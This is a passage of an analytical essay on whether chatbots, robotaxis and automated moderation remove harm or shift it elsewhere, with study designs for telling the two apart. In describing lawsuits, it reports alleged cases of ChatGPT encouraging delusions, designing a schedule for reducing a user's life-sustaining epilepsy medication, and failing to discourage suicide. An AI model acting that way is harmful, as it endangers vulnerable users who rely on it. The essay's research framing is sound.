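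Most people who show these signs don't die that week. At the global suicide rate, about 2,050 weekly users would die each week. Even if all of them were among the 1.8 million, they would make up fewer than one in 850 of that group. The estimate is therefore best read as a rough indication of how often a chatbot has an opportunity to help or harm someone in danger, which the simulated crises didn't provide.

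How well ChatGPT uses those opportunities is less clear. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. In a test using conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty, 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standard, up from 77%. Because the test was deliberately difficult, the remaining 9% can't be applied to 1.8 million people. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard is partly a matter of judgment.

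A later update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), deals with risks that emerge gradually. The system now keeps short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, so that it doesn't judge a later, harmless-looking question on its own. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company did not publish a new estimate of how many users are at risk.

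### People who say a chatbot stopped them

When a chatbot helps someone stay alive, there is no inquest or lawsuit, and the person may never tell anyone. Researchers hear about such cases mainly through surveys. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who had used the companion app Replika for at least a month. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

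These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they don't show that the app saved the lives of 3% of users. People often survive a suicidal crisis without a chatbot, and students who disliked Replika had probably stopped using it within the first month. A survey also can't include anyone who died. Lawsuits over suicides have the opposite bias, since they begin only when someone has died. Combining the two doesn't produce a rate, because neither shows how many people had similar conversations.

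In an invented example, good replies save one in 10,000 of the 1.8 million people at risk each week, and bad replies lead to the death of one in 20,000. The chatbot prevents 180 deaths and causes 90, so the relocation ratio is 0.5. The public could learn about all 90 deaths from families and courts without hearing of any of the 180 people who lived. If the two probabilities were swapped, the ratio would be 2, but the cases in the news might look similar.

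### What the attorneys general allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states' examples of harm include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

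The states may find it easier to prove that OpenAI misled the public than that ChatGPT caused a particular death. They can compare the company's public assurances with its internal documents, and don't have to work out what one teenager would otherwise have done. Proving that OpenAI misled people would not show how many were hurt. The lawsuits also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the eight filed in October share lawyers and long identical passages.

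### When the company runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It attributed the filing to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits may therefore have contributed to the bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company and turns the people it injured into creditors, who usually have to wait until secured lenders have been paid. Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, has declared bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In December the winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, roughly 3% of that valuation (Character.AI, 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales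 Auction*).

The sale still needed the court's approval. In this kind of sale, the buyer often gets the business free of most old claims, so the chatbots can keep running under a new owner while injured users compete for a share of the proceeds. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general filed a notice with the court insisting that any sale deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Character.AI says the service will continue and the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

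### Drivers, therapists and software companies

When a person in one of these roles hurts someone, there are established ways to find out who was responsible, and the injured person can often claim on insurance. In the United States, the usual arrangements look roughly like this:

| | Human driver | Licensed therapist | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Police and insurers | Licensing board | The company itself, or lawyers in a lawsuit |
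| Main evidence | Crash scene and witnesses | Treatment notes and testimony | Chat logs and internal documents |
| Source of compensation | Driver's insurance | Malpractice insurance | Company funds and any insurance |
| Way to stop the work | Loss of driving licence | Loss of professional licence | Court order, settlement or new law |

Attempts to hold human drivers responsible often fail too. The driver who first hit the pedestrian in San Francisco fled, whereas Cruise had recordings, a permit and money. California took a whole fleet off the road by suspending that permit, which no penalty against a single driver could do. Replacing drivers can therefore make responsibility easier to trace, if the company discloses what happened.

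Chatbot companies need no comparable permit in the United States. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. They call this practising medicine without a licence. A medical board could investigate a doctor who did the same and bar them from treating anyone else. A chatbot has no licence to revoke, so the parents have to sue and show that the product was defective or that the company was negligent.

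A chatbot leaves better evidence than most therapy sessions because its logs can preserve every word. If the company has also kept the model, investigators could rerun the same conversation hundreds of times, which is impossible with a therapy session, and measure how often the model produces the same dangerous reply. But the company usually holds both the logs and the model, and a family may have to go to court to see them.

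## Study designs that could tell removal from relocation

To find out whether an AI system reduced harm or moved it, researchers need at least two measurements of harm, one in the role the system took over and one among the people the harm would reach if it moved. A chat log can show how one conversation went wrong, but it doesn't provide this comparison.

### Two measures instead of one

Harm in the old role falls whether a system removes harm or relocates it. Relocation also raises harm to a linked group, so a study needs to name a measure of that harm beforehand. *Evidence Over Ideology* (2026), a study of traffic restrictions in London, uses this kind of paired test. It counts a result as displacement only if conditions improve inside the restricted zone and worsen on its boundary, both relative to the rest of the borough. It repeats the test with boundary strips of 250, 500 and 1,000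 metres because the result could depend on the strip's width.

| System | Harm that should fall | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Injuries per mile | Injuries per trip across all modes of travel |
| Therapy chatbots | Users' symptoms | Crisis visits among people who left care |
| AI companions | Loneliness after a chat | Time spent with other people |
| Automated moderation | Moderators' distress | Data workers' hours of graphic exposure, and wrongful removals among users |

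The taxi measure has to be per trip because injuries per mile can fall while more people get hurt. Suppose a city has 100 injuries over 100 million miles of driving. Robotaxis then add 10 million miles carrying people who used to take the bus, and injure two people. Injuries per mile fall by 7%, but the city has 102 injuries for the same number of trips.

For therapy chatbots, the second measure covers only people who left care, because in a count across all users, improvements among people who previously had no help could mask crises among those who left. This restriction makes the group small, so a study could find no rise in crisis visits even if there was one. The study must be large enough to detect a rise about as big as the fall it is being compared with.

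### Listing the affected groups before launch

Researchers should choose the second measure before the system launches. After launch, a company can pick whichever measure looks best, and some of the people affected may have left. A platform about to automate moderation would list its moderators, the data workers its contractors employ, the users who could lose posts or accounts, and the users who could be hurt by missed threats, and record how each group is doing.

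*Disrupted Companionship* offers a checklist of this kind for companies that plan to change or close an AI companion. It covers whether the change takes away something the relationship depends on, whether it affects especially vulnerable people, whether the company has explained it in time, and whether users get practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. The researchers kept only questions that someone could answer before the change. They applied it to 30 past changes on 19 platforms and found that 20 came without adequate warning and 22 without any practical help.

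### Staggered rollout

Robotaxis reach different cities at different times, so researchers can compare the change in injuries in cities that have them with the change in similar cities that don't have them yet. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) compares injuries in San Francisco before and after Waymo's arrival but has no comparison city, so it can't show how injuries would have changed without the robotaxis.

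No one seems to have published a staggered-rollout study of robotaxis and injuries yet, but economists have done many such studies of Uber and Lyft. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, describes a meta-analysis in which estimates of the effect on public transport use ranged from a 39% fall to a 146% rise. The average effects on transit, congestion and road deaths were all close to zero. A study that tracked how much ride-hailing took place in each neighbourhood each month found that it reduced traffic deaths by 5.2% in the areas where it operated. Robotaxi studies will need similar detail, because a study that records only whether Waymo operates in a city would treat a city where it drives one mile in several thousand the same as one where it drives one in fifty.

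Hall also warns about a statistical method that many of these studies used. In effect, it uses cities that got the service early as a comparison for cities that got it later, even though the early cities are still changing in response to the service. The effects also arrive at different speeds. People switch from the bus almost at once, but may take three to five years to sell a car and decades to move house. A study that stops after two years would miss much of the effect.

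Companies also choose where to launch, so robotaxi cities may differ from the rest in weather, wealth or traffic. Researchers would have to check that injuries followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the launch. They should also track injuries in nearby towns, since Uber drivers who lose customers in one city may start working in the next.

Gridwise made a simple comparison between drivers in five robotaxi cities and drivers in the rest of the United States, from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Ride-hailing platforms' fee rate fell by 17.6% in the robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% nationwide. Bonus pay per trip rose by 186% in the robotaxi cities and 41% nationwide. Competition from robotaxis might have pushed the platforms to give drivers better terms on each trip, even if drivers get fewer trips. But Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of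 robotaxis from other changes in those markets.

### Randomised offers of access

A clinic could ask everyone on its waiting list what they would use if they didn't have a therapy chatbot, then offer one to a randomly chosen half. It would compare people who were offered the chatbot with people who weren't, separately for those who answered "a therapist" and those who answered "nothing". Asking before making the offer prevents the offer from influencing the answers.

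People may misreport what a service replaced. Hall gives the example of a woman who sold her car because she can now call an Uber in an emergency. If a survey asks what the Uber replaced on a given day, she will say the bus. If ride-hailing had never existed, she would have kept the car and driven. Similarly, someone who gave up looking for a therapist because ChatGPT was available might say they would otherwise have had no help. A randomised study can partly correct for this, since the control group shows what people do without the offer, but it can't correct for decisions people made before the study began.

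Researchers can't randomise access to a chatbot that is already free to everyone, but they can randomise encouragement to use it. *The PRINTEMPS study* describes a French trial that randomised how local authorities in 34 areas promoted StopBlues, a suicide prevention app that anyone can download. The drawback is that many people ignore the promotion and some people in the other areas use the app anyway, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

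### Taking the system away

It can be easier to randomise people to give up an AI system than to receive one. In an experiment run between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues banned participants from using AI assistants for two weeks. This is the closest any recent experiment has come to the paired test, because it measured both loneliness and contact with other people. Loneliness fell when people gave up AI. They also reported dealing with more people each day, and this difference grew over the two weeks. The overall increase in time spent socialising could have been due to chance, but that difference also grew during the ban.

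The study also looked for downsides of the ban. Time spent working didn't change detectably, although this doesn't show whether people got as much done. The benefits of the ban were larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, but not for those who used it more hours a day. The researchers also asked participants how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the responses described an improvement, and another 42% described little or no change.

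The browser extension that enforced the ban also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new conversations, which would reveal use on a phone. The comparison group gave up AI for one day so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the comparison group kept to their bans. But 26% of the comparison group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn an $80 bonus instead of $5.71. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout.

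Companies also withdraw systems for their own reasons. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). The deadline was 25 November, with other restrictions until then (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). A researcher could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, before and after the ban. The younger group should spend more time with other people after the ban if companions had been displacing friends, and should make more crisis visits if companions had been helping some teenagers cope.

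No such study of the ban appears to exist, and one would have several problems. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, reports that signing up with a false age is easy. If half of the 17-year-olds kept chatting despite the ban, the measured effect would be about half the real one. Others may have moved to another app, and the study would then measure the effect of switching. Some users also describe benefits that a ban removes. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) wrote that many teenagers use these apps for "comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments".

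*Disrupted Companionship* uses withdrawals as natural experiments. The researchers chose 19 changes that had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the affected platforms, posted between 90 days before each change and 14 days after it, and used software to classify each post for signs of distress. To account for other events, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

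After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, though the 95% interval for the second estimate just includes no change. The rise in suicidal expression was considerably larger when a change removed something the relationship depended on. Loneliness rose more when the company gave users no practical help, which suggests that how a company closes a service may affect how much harm the closure does.

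These results measure the share of posts that show distress. That share rises if upset users post more after a shutdown and contented ones stay quiet, even if nobody's health has changed. The researchers also included most changes only if users had complained publicly, which skews the sample towards the worst ones. And the study covers only one side of the pair, because Reddit posts don't show whether people who lost a companion went on to see more of their friends.

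Comparing users' reactions to two product changes can help separate grief from ordinary annoyance about an update. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study that compared Reddit posts about Replika's removal of erotic role-play with posts about OpenAI's switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes were unpopular, but Replika's users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health.

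Even a perfect study of a withdrawal measures the effect of losing something people are used to, which is different from the effect of never having had it. People who quit smoking feel worse for a while, but this doesn't show that cigarettes were good for them. Follow-up therefore has to last well beyond 14 days.

### How large a suicide trial would have to be

Suicide is the outcome that matters most in the argument over chatbots, and it is also the hardest to study in a trial. Suppose 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, and a chatbot reduces this by 20%, to 11.2. The number of people needed in each arm of a one-year trial is:

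n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.00014 and p₂ is 0.000112. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The trial would need about 2.5 million people in each arm, and around 350 would die in one arm and 280 in the other. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 3.1 million per arm.

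This assumes that everyone in one arm uses the chatbot and nobody in the other does. If researchers can only encourage people to use it, and encouragement raises use by 20 percentage points, a 20% benefit to each extra user becomes a 4% difference between the arms. The trial then needs about 69 million people per arm.

OpenAI could enrol 5 million people without much trouble, since that is about 0.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users. It could release a safety update to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else. It is the only company large enough to run the trial, but it doesn't generally find out which of its users have died, so it would need outside records to measure the result.

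### Smaller trials and what they miss

Counting suicide attempts as well as deaths makes an effect easier to detect, because attempts are far more common. The French researchers expected 0.215% of people to attempt or die by suicide in a year. They calculated that they would need 1,229,350 people in total to detect an 11.6% fall in that rate, before allowing for the tendency of people in the same town to be alike. But a chatbot could change the number of attempts without changing the number of deaths, for instance by making attempts rarer but more dangerous.

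Researchers can also enrol only people at high risk. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes an American trial of patients, about 4% of whom were expected to attempt suicide within 18 months. The trial needed 6,500 people per arm to detect a 25% reduction in attempts. But such a trial recruits through a health system, so it would miss a teenager who has confided only in a chatbot.

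A study that measures suicidal thoughts needs fewer participants still. *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme* calculates that detecting a fall from 19% to 15% in the share of Indian adolescents with such thoughts takes 2,866 participants, or 4,557 after allowing for similarities among students at the same school. The great majority of people who think about suicide don't die by it, so a change in suicidal thoughts is weak evidence of a change in deaths. A chatbot might also make people more willing to admit to suicidal thoughts, which would look like harm.

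### Linking usage to other records

The other way to study millions of people is to use existing records. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* describes a staggered trial that uses suicide deaths as the outcome. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 184 deaths a year to detect a 20% fall, so they included the whole province of Noord-Brabant, which had 365 in 2017. *Protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial* describes an Australian trial at four sites that combines ambulance, emergency department and hospital data to count suicide attempts, and uses coroners' data for deaths. The trial compares these sites with the rest of New South Wales.

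Neither trial involves chatbots, but the same method would work for them if researchers knew who was using one. With users' consent, a company could share dates and amounts of use without the conversations, and a health service could match them to crisis visits. Insurance claims could show who had stopped seeing a therapist beforehand. That would directly provide the second measure for therapy chatbots. Some people will agree to this, since 326 of the 442 who answered Zhao and colleagues' last survey shared their ChatGPT usage data. But those who refuse may have the most to hide, and hospital records miss anyone who never reaches a hospital.

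Records are missing on what happens to moderators after they leave. Researchers would need to enrol moderators before a round of automation, enrol the new data workers as they start, and survey both groups every year, wherever they went. Detecting a fall in serious distress from 25% to 20% would take a manageable number of people, about 1,100 in each group, whereas detecting a fall of the same proportion in suicides would take millions. If as many dropped out as in the TaskUs study, where 131 of 311 moderators completed the third survey, each group would have to start with about 2,600. In the United States, the wage reports that employers file for unemployment insurance could show who had found another job, even among people who stopped answering surveys, but most moderators and data workers live in countries where that would be harder.

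### What companies know and outsiders don't

These studies need to combine data from technology companies with records of what later happened to the people involved, which hospitals, coroners and insurers hold. Waymo knows when its cars had a passenger and how often they braked hard, OpenAI knows whose conversations became more desperate, and Meta can log how long each reviewer looked at a violent video.

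Current rules close only part of this gap. For driverless cars, the missing figure is mileage, which Teoh and colleagues want companies to report monthly for every location. Without those reports, outsiders have to estimate it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* estimated Waymo's mileage from milestones the company had announced, such as 200 million miles in February 2026. It analysed 648 crashes in four metropolitan areas and left out Atlanta, Miami and other places where it had no reliable mileage.

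The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request unpublished data from large platforms, but it doesn't require platforms to report how many hours anyone spends viewing graphic material. A California law passed in 2025 requires companion chatbot operators to report, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those counts won't show what happened to the users afterward.

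### The cost of waiting for evidence

Demanding a full account of harm could delay systems that already save lives. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), chief executive Jonathan Adkins argues that "progress, not perfection" must be the standard for driverless cars, as it was for seat belts and airbags. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, a one-year pause at the same scale of operation would have allowed about 46 such crashes.

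That estimate assumes that every Waymo mile replaces a human-driven one, but only about 56% of the miles carry a passenger. If half of the passengers would otherwise have gone by private car and the rest by bus, on foot or not at all, every 100 Waymo miles replace only about 28 human-driven ones. Human drivers would have had about 14 serious-injury crashes over the replaced miles, compared with about 3 for Waymo, so the number of crashes that the pause would fail to prevent falls to about 11. Estimating the harm from a pause therefore requires some of the evidence that the pause is meant to gather.

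Most of these designs don't require postponing deployment. Waymo already enters cities one at a time, and publishing mileage wouldn't delay any launch. Adkins himself says safety officials need the information to monitor how these cars perform. A rule that every company must first prove it has moved no harm anywhere would delay launches, and no human taxi firm could meet it.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes a similar objection to blanket chatbot bans, which can cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The objection is weaker for chatbots than for driverless taxis, because there is much less evidence that children would lose a benefit. But it is also uncertain whether bans would remove harm or move it elsewhere, for example to apps with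 fewer safeguards.

A company can often collect evidence on whether harm is removed or relocated while it phases in a change. Character.AI left nearly four weeks between announcing its ban and the deadline. If it had closed teenagers' chats in random order over those weeks, researchers could have compared teenagers who had lost access with those who still had it, and the ban would still have been complete by the deadline.
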